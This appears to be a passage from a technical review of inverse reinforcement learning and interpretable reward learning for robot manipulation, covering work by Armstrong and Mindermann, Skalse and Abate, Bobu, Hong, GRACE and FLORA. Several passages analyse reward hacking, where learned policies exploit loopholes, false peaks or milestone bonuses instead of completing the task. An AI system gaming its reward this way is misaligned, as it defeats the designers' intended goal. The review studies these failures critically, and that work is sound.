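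Bobu and colleagues saw the effect of habit when they asked 12 people to guide a seven-joint JACO arm carrying a cup from a cupboard shelf to a table, keeping the cup close to the table. The robot's feature added up the cup's distance from the table over all waypoints, so the best trajectory dropped at once to just above the tabletop and stayed there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which is smoother and more natural but scores poorly under the robot's formula.

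More demonstrations average out random mistakes, but they don't correct systematic ones. Suppose the teacher would take path B, around the laptop, 80% of the time on an arm that moves freely. This arm's elbow is stiff on that side, so the teacher takes B only 30% of the time. The algorithm then calculates R(B) − R(A) = ln(0.3/0.7) ≈ −0.85. Starting from zero, maximum entropy IRL returns a weight of −0.42 on length and +0.42 on closeness to the laptop. The positive weight rewards the robot for carrying coffee closer to the laptop, even though the teacher wanted to protect it.

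### Can behaviour separate preferences from mistakes?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can't support the obvious remedy of inferring the teacher's mistakes along with the reward. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, habits and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). To make the task as easy as possible, they assume the observer knows this policy exactly.

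Even then, every reward function fits, because a planner may ignore the reward and always produce the observed policy, whether the reward is for protecting the laptop or for soaking it. Demonstrations in more environments can remove much of the ambiguity when the teacher is perfectly rational, but they don't help here, because every reward still fits with some planner in those environments. Armstrong and Mindermann add, from work on corrupted reward signals, that whatever policy the robot follows, there is some reward under which that policy falls short of the best one by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

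When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward, and find that some absurd explanations are among the simplest.

| Planner | Reward | The teacher, on this account |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy | Zero everywhere | Wants nothing |
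| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the teacher does, 0 for anything else | Enjoys each movement for its own sake and never errs |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the teacher does, 0 for anything else | Dislikes each movement and always does the worst thing |

They argue that no explanation that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. Applying a planner to a reward takes very little code, so a program for such an explanation is also nearly a program for the policy. Each explanation in the table comes close to the minimum complexity because it consists of the policy plus a few lines of code.

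They also expect any realistic account of a person to be much longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. This is a conjecture, which they support with evidence such as disagreement between cultures, and between individuals, about what counts as rational. Program length also depends on the programming language, and the proofs apply to languages in which the basic operations are short. A further result, which doesn't need the conjecture, is that reversing the sign of the reward in the realistic account, and having the planner reverse it back, produces an account that is only slightly longer and predicts the same behavior. The new account describes a teacher who wants to ruin the laptop but plans so badly that they act exactly as the real teacher does.

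Armstrong and Mindermann themselves see "no reason for despair". People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. A few such assumptions about the planner and the reward might let an algorithm infer the rest.

In the stiff-elbow example, the learned weights depend on what the designer assumes. Suppose the designer assumes only that nobody wants coffee near a laptop, so the weight on closeness can't be positive. A fit that starts from zero then gives a weight of −0.85 on length and zero on closeness. The robot no longer favors paths near the laptop, but it doesn't avoid them either. An assumption about how the elbow affects the teacher works better. Suppose the teacher also gives demonstrations with the laptop removed, and takes path B in 5% of them. If the elbow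 hinders the teacher equally in both scenes, its effect and the effect of length cancel when we subtract the log-odds of path B with the laptop from the log-odds without it. The weight on closeness is ln(0.05/0.95) − ln(0.3/0.7) ≈ −2.1, which strongly penalizes paths near the laptop.

The demonstrations can't confirm that the elbow has the same effect in both scenes. A teacher who likes coffee near laptops but moves the arm against that preference whenever a laptop is present would produce the same percentages. Few engineers need to worry about such a teacher, but it is hard to find assumptions that exclude absurd teachers and still allow for ordinary ones. Even the modest assumption that the teacher usually takes the path they prefer is false for the teacher with the stiff elbow. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn teachers' biases from demonstrations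 across similar tasks, and concluded that this was difficult without prior knowledge.

### How much does a wrong model of the person matter?

Designers' assumptions about people are always somewhat wrong. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors are harmless, given unlimited data. If an algorithm assumes that the teacher is always optimal, no error is harmless. The noisily rational model of Ramachandran and Amir is much more tolerant, and leads to a reward with the right optimal policies as long as the teacher takes every action at least sometimes and the best ones most often. Someone with shaky hands can meet this condition, but the teacher with the stiff elbow doesn't.

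If the learned reward must also rank all other policies correctly, the model tolerates only a wrong value of β. Maximum causal entropy IRL likewise tolerates only a wrong weight on the entropy bonus.

None of these models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. This is a problem for robot arms because a short-sighted teacher discounts the future more than the algorithm assumes, and a teacher who misjudges the arm's inertia plans with the wrong dynamics. However, Skalse and Abate require the learned reward to have exactly the right optimal policies. They expect a slightly wrong discount factor to give roughly the right ones, but their 2022 paper doesn't analyse this. The problem can also disappear if the designer knows enough about the form of the reward. For example, when only a single transition earns reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policy is best.

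Hong and colleagues measure the error in the human model by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's real policy and the assumed one, and the error in the reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters. Their first result concerns the worst case in tasks with continuous actions. For any set of demonstrations and any assumed model, there is a demonstrator whose policy is arbitrarily close to the model in every state, but whose inferred reward is wrong by more than half the largest possible squared distance.

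Their example has one reward parameter θ, between 0 and 1. When θ is near 0, actions near 0 earn the most, and when θ is near 1, actions near 1 do. The demonstrator behaves as the model predicts, except that if θ is below 0.001, they become a billion times more likely to choose an action inside a tiny window, say around 0.9. If the window is narrow enough, this barely changes the policy as a whole. But if the recorded action is 0.9, the algorithm infers a high θ when the true value is almost zero. Hong and colleagues consider such a demonstrator unlikely in practice, because the deviation has to occur exactly where the data are.

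Their second result shows that a condition called strong log-concavity rules out such quirks. Roughly, once an increase in a reward parameter has made an action less attractive, a further increase can't make it attractive again. If both the real and the assumed policy meet the condition with a constant c, the expected squared error in the reward is at most 2/c times the average divergence between the policies, so a better model of the person guarantees a tighter limit on the error. Hong and colleagues describe a simple navigation problem that violates the condition.

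The guarantee can be very loose. For a teacher with wrong beliefs about the dynamics, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence by

2 |A| Rmax Δ / (1 − γ)²,

where |A| is the number of actions, Rmax is the largest reward and Δ is the largest error in the believed transition probabilities. With five actions, a largest reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, an error of only 0.01 gives a bound of 1,000, which is too large to be useful.

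Hong and colleagues' experiments are more encouraging than the bound. In three small gridworlds, the demonstrator could stop at a safe waypoint worth 1 or risk a longer route past lava to a goal of unknown value. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated the 30% chance of slipping in the wrong direction, and others were short-sighted. In both cases, a small divergence from the assumed policy led to a small error in the inferred value of the goal. The researchers also collected trajectories from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The error in the inferred position of the landing pad shrank as the researchers moved the assumed model from near-optimal play towards a policy cloned from these players.

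Skalse and Abate dispute how far this generalises. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they point out that two sets of reward values can be very far apart when one is just a multiple of the other, and very close when they rank policies in opposite orders. They instead use a distance that ignores shaping, redistribution between outcomes and scale, and is zero only if two rewards rank all policies identically. They conclude that very mild errors in the human model can cause very large errors in the reward. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward fits the data best, which is rarely true.

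The two conclusions are compatible. In each experiment by Hong and colleagues, only one number was unknown, so the algorithm had few ways to go wrong. Skalse and Abate's conclusion concerns what can happen across a large set of possible rewards. A robot-arm reward with a short list of weights falls between these cases, and neither group tested one. Chan and colleagues provide some practical evidence from random decision problems and a simulated car. Inference was far worse when the algorithm wrongly assumed noisy rationality than when it knew the demonstrator's bias. A known bias sometimes made the reward easier to infer.

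### When the person cares about something the robot doesn't measure

A teacher can also look irrational because the reward has no feature for what they care about. Someone who carries the cup in a wide arc to keep it away from their own body seems to be wandering if the robot measures only speed, distance to the table and distance to the laptop. Even Bayesian IRL only compares the plausibility of its candidate rewards, so one can rank highest although all of them lack the feature that explains the teacher's behavior.

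Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate β for each candidate reward instead of fixing it in advance. Suppose there are three paths, where X is short, Y avoids the laptop, and Z avoids the person. The robot considers two rewards, one that penalises only length and one that penalises only closeness to the laptop. Under the first, X has a penalty of 0 and the others have a penalty of 1. Under the second, Y has a penalty of 0 and the others have a penalty of 1. If the teacher takes Y, the second reward with β = 3 gives that choice a probability of 91%, so that reward explains the choice well. If the teacher takes Z, both rewards give that choice a probability of about 5% with β = 3 and 33% with β = 0. The better estimate under either reward is then β = 0, which means the teacher chose at random. When β is low for every candidate reward, the robot can stop and ask, or disregard the demonstration.

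Scaling up the weights has the same effect as raising β, so Bobu and colleagues consider only weight vectors of length 1. They approximate the sum over all trajectories with 1,500 samples, which they obtain by optimising randomly chosen rewards.

They tested the method on demonstrations that the 12 people gave with the JACO arm. When the task was to avoid the laptop, which the robot could measure, ten of the 12 demonstrations gave the right weights with a high β. The other two came too close to the laptop, which lowered the best estimate of β for all 12 together to about 1, compared with about 100 for a single good demonstration, but the weights were still right. When the task was to keep the cup away from the person's body, which the robot had no feature for, β was low for every candidate.

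The method failed when the participants started from a different position, although the arm's start and end points stayed the same. Some people who were trying to protect their clothes also happened to steer clear of the laptop, and the robot inferred from such a demonstration, with high confidence, that they cared about the laptop. The resulting weights are easy to read and fit the movement well, but they misrepresent what the person cared about. Including people whose paths did not avoid the laptop lowered the robot's confidence. Lowering the cup gradually caused the opposite problem. The robot had the right feature, but single demonstrations looked noisy, and it needed all 12 to identify the feature clearly.

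Bobu and colleagues apply the same idea when a person pushes the arm to correct it during a task. The robot calculates how the push u changes its features, and finds the gentlest push u* that would have changed them equally. It then estimates

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the assumed cost of effort. Suppose the robot measures only height above the table, and the person twists the cup upright, which also lowers it slightly. A much gentler push straight down would have lowered it as much, so β is small and the robot barely changes its weights.

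Another 12 people tried this on the real arm, correcting either the cup's height or its tilt. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, estimating β left its final behaviour significantly closer to the desired behaviour than a fixed β did. When it had the feature, the two methods did not differ significantly. Participants' ratings of unwanted changes differed significantly between the methods, but their ratings of whether the robot understood or completed the task as they wanted did not. That is unsurprising, since a robot that disregards a correction still lacks the feature it needs to keep the cup upright, and someone has to teach it that feature.

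Bobu and colleagues warn that it becomes harder to detect that a reward is missing something as the set of possible rewards grows, because a flexible reward can fit almost any single movement. The robot then needs many varied demonstrations to rule out every candidate. The gap is easy to detect when the reward has only three named features, but a neural network could fit the wide arc around the person's body without any sign that something was missing.

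### Learning the link from behaviour to reward

In *Supervised Reward Inference* (SRI), Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a neural network to predict rewards from behaviour, without a model of the demonstrator. They collect the training behaviour on practice tasks whose rewards are already known. One part of the network compresses a set of trajectories into a list of numbers that represents the task. Another part uses this list to predict the reward in a given state. Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and known rewards. For a new task, the network needs only the trajectories.

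The known rewards supply the information that Armstrong and Mindermann showed behaviour lacks. The network can even learn to correct for a demonstrator who always reaches for the mirror image of the goal. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a network flexible enough to represent the answer, SRI's predictions approach the average of the rewards that remain plausible given the behaviour. A robot that optimises this average does as well as the behaviour allows. However, the average can hide that two different goals are still possible, as with the two coasters in the Bayesian example.

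The experiments used simulated robot arms from the Meta-World benchmark, with scripted programs in place of people. In the full version, SRI trained on 1,280 practice tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states with known rewards. The score is 1 if the robot ends at the goal and 0 if it gets no closer than it started.

In one test, the demonstrator gestured towards where an object should go but never picked it up. A robot trained on SRI's reward scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for one trained on the true reward. Behavioural cloning, GAIL and AIRL all scored zero or less. In a harder test, the demonstrator circled the wrong position.

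| Training data for SRI | Reaching | Picking and placing |
|---|---|---|
| 1,280 tasks, 10,000 labelled states each | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 80 tasks, 1,000 labelled states each | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| 80 tasks, 100 labelled states each | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| No SRI (robot trained on the true reward) | 0.96 | 0.90 |

A laboratory that collects its data by hand may therefore manage reaching, but probably not picking and placing. When the labelled states didn't cover everything the robot might try, SRI sometimes learned rewards with false peaks that the robot could exploit. SRI matched or beat Shah and colleagues' method, which learns the planner first, on the gridworld benchmark they had designed for biased demonstrators.

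SRI still assumes that people behave in the new task as they did in the practice tasks. With real people, the designer would probably have to assign them goals during practice, as Bobu and colleagues did, and then assume that they pursue their own goals the same way. The arm also has to stay the same. If everyone practised on an arm that moved freely, the network would have no examples of how a stiff elbow affects people's choices, and it could infer, as maximum entropy IRL did, that the teacher wants the coffee near the laptop.

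## Can a reward be learned in a form that people can read?

A reward with three named features is easy to read, but it may leave out something the teacher cares about. A neural network might capture the missing part, but nobody can read it. Several research groups have tried a compromise in which an algorithm searches for the features or rules, but only among rewards with a form that people can follow, such as a short sum, a decision tree or a computer program.

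### Weighted sums with automatically selected features

*Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues, 2024) keeps the weighted sum but has an algorithm choose the features. The candidates are the robot's state variables and the products of two or three of them. A robot with 17 state variables has up to 1,139 candidates, far too many to fit reliably to the 150 demonstrations available for most of the tasks. Kalakrishnan and colleagues also selected features automatically, but from a list a designer had written.

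The selection relies on the maximum entropy model. If actions have predictable outcomes, the log-probability of a trajectory is its total reward minus a constant. A feature that belongs in the reward should therefore tend to have higher (or lower) totals in more probable trajectories. Nobody knows the true probabilities, so the algorithm estimates them:

1. It estimates how common each state is in the demonstrations, and how common each pair of consecutive states is. Together these give an estimated log-probability for each trajectory.
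2. It adds some trajectories from a barely trained policy and gives them log-probabilities from the bottom tenth of the experts' range.
3. For each candidate feature separately, it tests how strongly the feature's total is related to the log-probability, and it keeps the 10 to 20 strongest.
4. It fits the weights of these features with maximum entropy IRL.

Testing one feature at a time is fast, but it gives the same score to closeness to the laptop and closeness to a notepad that always lies beside it. The poor trajectories in step 2 matter because a careful teacher may never vary an important feature. If every demonstration keeps the cup perfectly upright, only the added trajectories can show that uprightness makes a difference.

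Baimukashev and colleagues tested the method on four simulated walking and running robots. The table gives the true reward earned by policies trained on each kind of reward.

| Robot | Selected features | Sum of selected features | Sum of hand-picked features | AIRL | Known true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 12 | 5,514 | 4,991 | 5,264 | 6,806 |
| Walker2d | 16 | 3,108 | 1,233 | 1,856 | 4,242 |
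| Hopper | 10 | 2,110 | 975 | 1,289 | 2,901 |
| Ant | 20 | 2,236 | 1,095 | −1,189 | 1,970 |

The reward built from the selected features gave better results than the AIRL network and was much smaller than that network, which had 609 parameters. Its higher score than the true reward on Ant means little, because both scores have standard deviations of more than 900. Across 150 HalfCheetah trajectories from the expert data, the learned reward had a correlation of 0.78 with the true reward.

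The HalfCheetah reward is short enough to print in full:

R = (1.59 − 0.03s0 + 0.57s11 − 0.06s16 + 0.21s0² + 0.21s0s11)s8 + (0.31s1 − 0.38s2 − 0.83s0s2)s6 − 1.24s9² + 1.03s10²s5 + 0.57s1s3.

Here s8 is the robot's forward velocity. The algorithm rescales every variable to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The large weight of 1.59 on s8 favours speed, as the true reward does. Baimukashev and colleagues also point to the negative weights on s2 and s16, which they read as penalties on joint speed, similar to the true reward's penalty on effort.

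The formula doesn't support that second reading, so evidently even the people who developed the method can misread twelve terms that fit on two lines. The term −0.06s16s8 lowers the reward when s16 is positive and the robot is moving faster than average, but it raises the reward when s16 is negative. A penalty on joint speed would have to treat both directions alike, for instance by squaring s16. The products also make the effect of forward velocity depend on other variables. If s11 is three standard deviations below average and the other variables are at their averages, the weight on forward velocity is 1.59 − 3 × 0.57 = −0.12, and running faster lowers the reward.

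A reward in this form is easy to edit. When Baimukashev and colleagues doubled the weight on the forward-velocity term, the robot's average speed rose from 0.12 to 0.17, and when they halved it, the speed fell to 0.09. Both changes are in the right direction, but the standard deviations within each condition are larger than the differences in average speed.

The paper opens by citing robotic manipulation as a motivation, but none of its experiments, including those in the appendix, uses a robot arm. The demonstrations came from trained policies, not people. Products of state variables would also be awkward features for the coffee task. If the mug is at (x, y) and the laptop at (u, v), the squared distance between them is x² − 2xu + u² + y² − 2yv + v². A reader would have to recognise a distance from the weights on six products, and if the algorithm dropped one, the other five would no longer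 measure distance.

### Decision trees

A decision tree sorts states into groups, called leaves, with a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the mug is less than 20 cm from the laptop. All states in a leaf get the same reward. The two tree methods below learn from preferences, which a person gives by picking the better of two recorded trajectories. Strictly speaking, this is not IRL, but it raises the same question of whether people can read the learned reward.

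Bewley and Lecue (2021), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, use about 600 comparisons, which take a person roughly an hour. Their algorithm converts the comparisons into a score for each trajectory and spreads that score evenly over the trajectory's steps. The reward for each leaf of the reward tree is the average score of the steps that fall into it.

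Suppose two mug trajectories have 20 steps each, and their scores, estimated from the comparisons, are 10 and −10, or 0.5 and −0.5 per step. The better trajectory spends 2 steps within 20 cm of the laptop, and the worse one spends 8. The leaf for states within 20 cm gets the average reward of its 10 steps, (2 × 0.5 − 8 × 0.5) / 10 = −0.3, and the leaf for all other states gets (18 × 0.5 − 12 × 0.5) / 30 = 0.1. The algorithm keeps adding the test that most reduces the variation within leaves. It then removes tests one by one and keeps the tree that best balances fitting the comparisons with having few leaves.

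Bewley and Lecue tested reward trees on four simulated tasks, none of which uses a robot arm. When a program made the comparisons according to a known reward, policies trained on the trees matched policies trained on that reward in two tasks and did slightly worse in the other two. When 62 people made the comparisons, the trees still worked for balancing a pendulum and landing a spacecraft, but not for driving a car to a goal or crossing a maze.

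The car's tree shows what went wrong. It correctly gave the highest reward for reaching the goal, but it also penalised leaving a narrow corridor straight ahead of the starting position. The car always started facing the same way, and in most of the successful recordings it drove forwards. Because the algorithm spreads credit evenly over a trajectory, staying in the corridor got credit that should have gone to reaching the goal. In one episode near the end of training, the car drove straight ahead although the goal was behind it.

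Bewley and Lecue also had one person make comparisons while a policy was training. In the spacecraft task, the first tree rewarded being close to the ground at any vertical speed, and the lander crashed. They then spread the same number of comparisons over a longer part of training, so that the person could react to what the lander was doing. The new tree was as easy to read as the first, but it penalised descending faster than a threshold, and the lander slowed as it approached the ground.

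Tests on single variables work poorly on camera images, because one pixel carries almost no information about a scene. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (Kalra and Brown, 2023) therefore uses tests that combine all the inputs. Each test computes a weighted sum of the inputs, or applies a small neural-network layer for complex images, and converts the result into a probability of taking the left branch. Since these probabilities change smoothly with the weights, ordinary neural-network training can adjust the whole tree at once.

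The tree can then produce a reward in two ways. Suppose a state has a 60% probability of reaching a leaf worth 1 and a 40% probability of reaching a leaf worth 0. The hard reward is the value of the most probable leaf alone, 1, so a reader can trace it back through a few tests. The soft reward is the average of all leaves weighted by probability, 0.6, which is harder to trace because every test in the tree contributes to it.

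Kalra and Brown compared both with ordinary neural-network rewards. In CartPole, an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and the maximum score is 200. In the digit tasks, an agent moves around a grid of handwritten digit images, and the score is a percentage of the best possible total. For the two Atari games, the table shows the mean of the middle half of the results from the better of two ways of training the tree.

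| Task | Hard tree reward | Soft tree reward | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 200 | 191 | 156 |
| Digits 0 to 3 | 95% | 98% | 99.5% |
| Digits 0 to 9 | 93% | 97% | 98% |
| Breakout | 17 | 29 | 49 |
| Beam Rider | 64 | 95 | 255 |

Using the readable version reduces performance only slightly in simple tasks but greatly in the Atari games. Kalra and Brown suspect that hard rewards are too sparse in those games. A soft reward changes a little with almost every movement, which helps the agent learn, while a hard reward stays the same until the state crosses into another leaf.

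Larger trees are also harder to read. The CartPole tree has three tests, and Kalra and Brown could show each as a heat map of pole angle and cart position. The tree for ten digits has 15 tests, and they struggled to work out how it sorted the images.

In CartPole, the simulated preferences depended on keeping the pole upright and the cart on its track, but the heat maps showed that the tree had learned only about the pole. In the recordings, the pole nearly always fell long before the cart could leave the track, so the comparisons contained almost no information about the track. The policy still got a perfect score from the usual starting position, but when the cart started at the edge of the track, the policy trained on the hard reward scored about 8, compared with 172 for one trained on the true reward. A neural-network reward had the same fault, and its policy scored 21, but finding the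 fault required training and testing a policy.

### Programs written by a language model

A program can express conditions that are awkward to write as a sum or a tree, for example that opening the blue door counts only after the red one is open. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026) have a language model write the reward in Python from demonstrations. Earlier methods of this kind needed a description of the task or access to the true reward, but GRACE needs neither.

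Standard training can't adjust a program in small steps, so GRACE uses an evolutionary search:

1. The language model sees some expert trajectories and writes a first set of reward programs.
2. GRACE scores each program with the loss from adversarial IRL. The score is high if the program gives high rewards to the expert's states and low rewards to states from other policies.
3. It picks programs to improve, favouring those with high scores. The language model receives the code, examples of states that the code misjudged and the rewards it gave them, and writes a new version.
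4. The best programs go into the next round.

For the simulated walking robots, Sapora and colleagues added a fifth step, which they repeated ten times. They trained a policy on the best program and added the policy's trajectories to the examples that should get low rewards. If the policy had exploited a loophole in the reward, those trajectories became evidence against that reward. Each of these tasks took about 2,000 calls to the language model.

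Sapora and colleagues say they chose the adversarial loss to make the rewards transferable. But Fu and colleagues' proof doesn't cover GRACE, because the proof depends on a separate score for each state that absorbs the shaping, and GRACE's formula has no such score.

The table shows the true reward earned on the walking robots. GPT-4o and Qwen3-Coder-30B are the two language models.

| Robot | Known true reward | GRACE, GPT-4o | GRACE, Qwen3 | GAIL, 10 demonstrations | GAIL, 200 | AIRL, 200 |
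|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,143 | 2,106 | 1,902 | 2,056 | 2,028 |
| Walker | 2,675 | 2,072 | 2,229 | 790 | 1,982 | 2,108 |
| Ant | 6,239 | 5,707 | 6,085 | 3,871 | 5,521 | 4,308 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809 | 5,921 | 4,772 | 6,521 | 6,512 |

GRACE does well on the first three robots, but both adversarial methods beat it on the humanoid when they have 200 demonstrations. Sapora and colleagues suggest that the language model handles the long lists of numbers that describe a humanoid's state poorly. AIRL scores 4,308 on Ant in these experiments but −1,189 in those of Baimukashev and colleagues, who used a different version of the simulation and 150 demonstrations. The apparent advantage of a readable reward can therefore depend a lot on how well the researchers got the unreadable one to work.

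The other experiments used BabyAI, a grid world in which an agent follows instructions such as "go to the red ball", and the clock app on a simulated Android phone. No experiment involved a robot arm. In BabyAI, GRACE with eight expert trajectories per task usually did at least as well as GAIL with 2,000. These tasks suit programs well because the state already lists the type and colour of every object, which a robot arm's camera does not provide.

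Sapora and colleagues print one of the programs for Hopper, a one-legged robot. It is about 30 lines long, with a comment above each group of instructions. One comment describes a strong bonus for negative values of "feature 0", because the expert's values are typically negative. But the instruction below it adds 2 × min(0, feature 0) to the reward, which penalises negative values. If feature 0 is −1, this instruction subtracts 2 and a later line subtracts another 0.5. If feature 0 is +1, the program subtracts only 2, so it penalises negative values more than positive ones.

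The comments on this reward are misleading, and a reader who checks the arithmetic still needs the simulator's documentation to find out what feature 0 is. The program for setting a timer on the phone uses meaningful names throughout, but it is about 220 lines long.

### Programs for robot arms

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pixels*, apply the idea to manipulation. Their method, FLORA, learns a reward program from five demonstrations of a task. A hand-sized program can't interpret raw pixels, so other models first turn the video into coordinates:

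1. For each type of task, a person or a detection model marks the gripper, the object and the target in one reference image. By hand, this takes about a minute.
2. A vision network finds the same regions in the first frame of every new recording.
3. Another network tracks points in these regions in three dimensions.
4. FLORA expresses the points relative to the object, so that moving the camera or the object changes the numbers as little as possible.

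The reward program takes the points at the start of the attempt and at the current moment, and returns a progress score, φ, and the current stage of the task. GPT-4.1 writes the structure of the program, and a separate optimiser tunes the thresholds and weights in it.

FLORA scores a candidate program on three measures: how often its stages match labels that GPT-4.1 gave the demonstrations, how steadily its progress score rises over time, and how rarely the resulting shaping reward is negative. It tunes the numbers in the program on 60% of the demonstrations and uses the rest to check whether the program generalises. FLORA then gives GPT-4.1 the scores and plots of the progress curves, and GPT-4.1 revises the code. The whole search takes one to eight hours per task.

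Like XIRL, FLORA therefore learns what progress looks like and does not infer which trade-offs the teacher was making.

Xu and colleagues use φ as the potential in potential-based shaping, which leaves the optimal policies unchanged. If the robot earned φ itself at every step, it could collect reward forever by hovering near the target. With shaping and γ = 0.99, an arm that hovers where φ = 1 instead earns 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 per step.

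Shaping has a drawback in long tasks. An arm that lifts an object and drops it at the last moment loses all the credit it earned on the way, so its total is almost the same as if it had never grasped the object. Xu and colleagues found that this made training unstable. They therefore divide progress into levels, or milestones, and record the highest level m reached so far, which never falls. The reward becomes

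R′ = R + [γφ(s′) − φ(s)] + [γΨ(m′) − Ψ(m)],

where R is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and Ψ(m) is the sum of the bonuses for the milestones up to m.

They prove that this preserves the optimal policy by treating m as part of the state. Let Φ(s, m) = φ(s) + Ψ(m). The added terms are then γΦ(s′, m′) − Φ(s, m), which is ordinary shaping in a problem whose states are pairs (s, m), so the optimal policies for that problem stay the same. Neither the success signal nor the movements of the arm and the objects depend on m, so two situations that differ only in m offer the same future rewards. A policy that is optimal for the pairs is therefore also optimal in the original task.

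On this basis, Xu and colleagues claim that FLORA eliminates reward hacking "by construction". That claim is too strong even if the proof is right, because the proof covers tasks that continue indefinitely, and real attempts end. When an attempt ends, shaping is harmless only if the final potential is zero, and the milestone bonuses don't automatically drop to zero.

Suppose success is worth 1 and each of ten milestones is worth 0.2. One policy always passes nine milestones but never finishes. Another passes all ten and finishes in half its attempts, and passes none in the rest. If only success counts, their average scores are 0 and 0.5. If the robot also keeps its milestone bonuses when an attempt ends, the averages are 1.8 and 1.5 (ignoring φ and discounting), so the policy that never finishes scores higher. The guarantee therefore depends on how the training code handles the end of an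 attempt.

A more basic limit is that the guarantee only preserves whichever policy is best under the success signal R, so someone still has to specify success correctly. In the real-robot experiments, a classifier provided this signal. If it accepted a half-open lid, opening the lid halfway would be optimal with or without FLORA. An arm that scratched the box while opening it would also receive no penalty.

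The theorem also applies only to optimal policies, and a real robot has perhaps an hour to learn one. Xu and colleagues give the example of a peg that jams in its hole. The arm has to pull back before it can try again at a better angle, but pulling back lowers φ and earns a negative reward. Inserting the peg properly afterwards would make up for this loss, so the best policy is still to pull back. During training, though, the immediate penalty makes the arm less likely to learn to pull back.

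The experimental results are nevertheless good. In eight simulated tasks from Meta-World, Xu and colleagues used each learned reward to rank successful, partly successful and random attempts, then compared the rankings with those from the simulator's hand-written reward. The correlation was 0.80 for FLORA and 0.53 for ReWiND, the best of the neural-network rewards. Policies trained with FLORA succeeded 96% of the time on the four easier tasks and 42% on the four harder ones.

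They then trained a real seven-joint Franka arm and tested each policy 20 times. For the last three rows, they kept the reward from the original box and trained a new policy.

| Task | Training time | Success signal only | ReWiND | FLORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a box | 20 min | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| Insert a peg | 20 min | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| Unscrew a bulb | 60 min | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Open the box after a 10 × 10 cm shift | 30 min | 0 | 0 | 19 |
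| Open the box, camera turned about 45° | 30 min | 0 | 2 | 15 |
| Open two other boxes | 30 min | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 18 and 17 |

ReWiND caught up on the first two tasks after 40 minutes of training but failed almost completely when the camera or the box changed. This is some of the best evidence that a learned reward can transfer on a real robot arm, at least between boxes with the same kind of hinge.

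Part of the benefit seems to come from the program's restricted form. When Xu and colleagues replaced the program with a neural network that received the same tracked points, the network followed the progress of successful attempts slightly better but was worse at recognising failures, so the ranking correlation fell from 0.80 to 0.60. With only five successful demonstrations, a flexible network can learn little more than how much time has passed, while a program based on distances and angles can make fewer kinds of mistakes.

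The program still depends on good demonstrations. When Xu and colleagues replaced all five demonstrations of a lever-pulling task with noisy ones, the ranking correlation for a new lever position fell from 0.92 to 0.13, although the progress score still rose perfectly with time.

### What a readable form leaves open

FLORA's program reads coordinates produced by neural networks. If a hand covers the lid and the tracker follows the hand instead, the reward can be wrong even if every line of the program is correct. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that hidden objects may degrade the reward. Someone who wants to know what the arm will do must therefore trust the tracker or test it separately.

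Another difficulty in reading FLORA's reward is that the program of distances and stages only supplies shaping, so by the theorem it can't affect which behaviour is best. That depends on the success signal, which on the real arm came from the classifier. An engineer can learn from the program how the robot is being guided, but has to examine the classifier to find out what the goal is.

Readable rewards can also be wrong in simple ways. In a BabyAI task where the agent must open two doors in a given order, GRACE often wrote programs that ignored the order. In another task, where the agent must move two balls to different rooms, some programs checked that it had picked up and dropped both balls but not where it had dropped them. A programmer who knew the task could spot either mistake in the code, but the search accepted the programs because they separated the expert's states from the other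 examples it had. Sapora and colleagues note that one suitable example of a failure is enough to correct such an error.

None of these groups tested whether other people could understand the rewards. Baimukashev and colleagues call theirs "compact and interpretable" in the abstract, and support this with their own reading of the HalfCheetah formula. Bewley and Lecue recruited 62 people, but only to compare videos, and interpreted the trees themselves. Kalra and Brown also interpreted their own heat maps and images. Sapora and colleagues treat Python code as inherently interpretable, and Xu and colleagues measured only how well FLORA's programs work.

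Researchers could test readability by showing the Hopper program or the HalfCheetah formula to engineers who had not worked on it and asking them to predict which of two movements earns more reward. The reversed bonus in the Hopper code would be a good first case.

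## What does inspecting a learned reward reveal, and does it help people?

Anyone with access to a neural-network reward can feed it situations and study the rewards it outputs, even though the network can't be written out as ten terms or thirty lines of Python. Several post-hoc explanation methods work this way.

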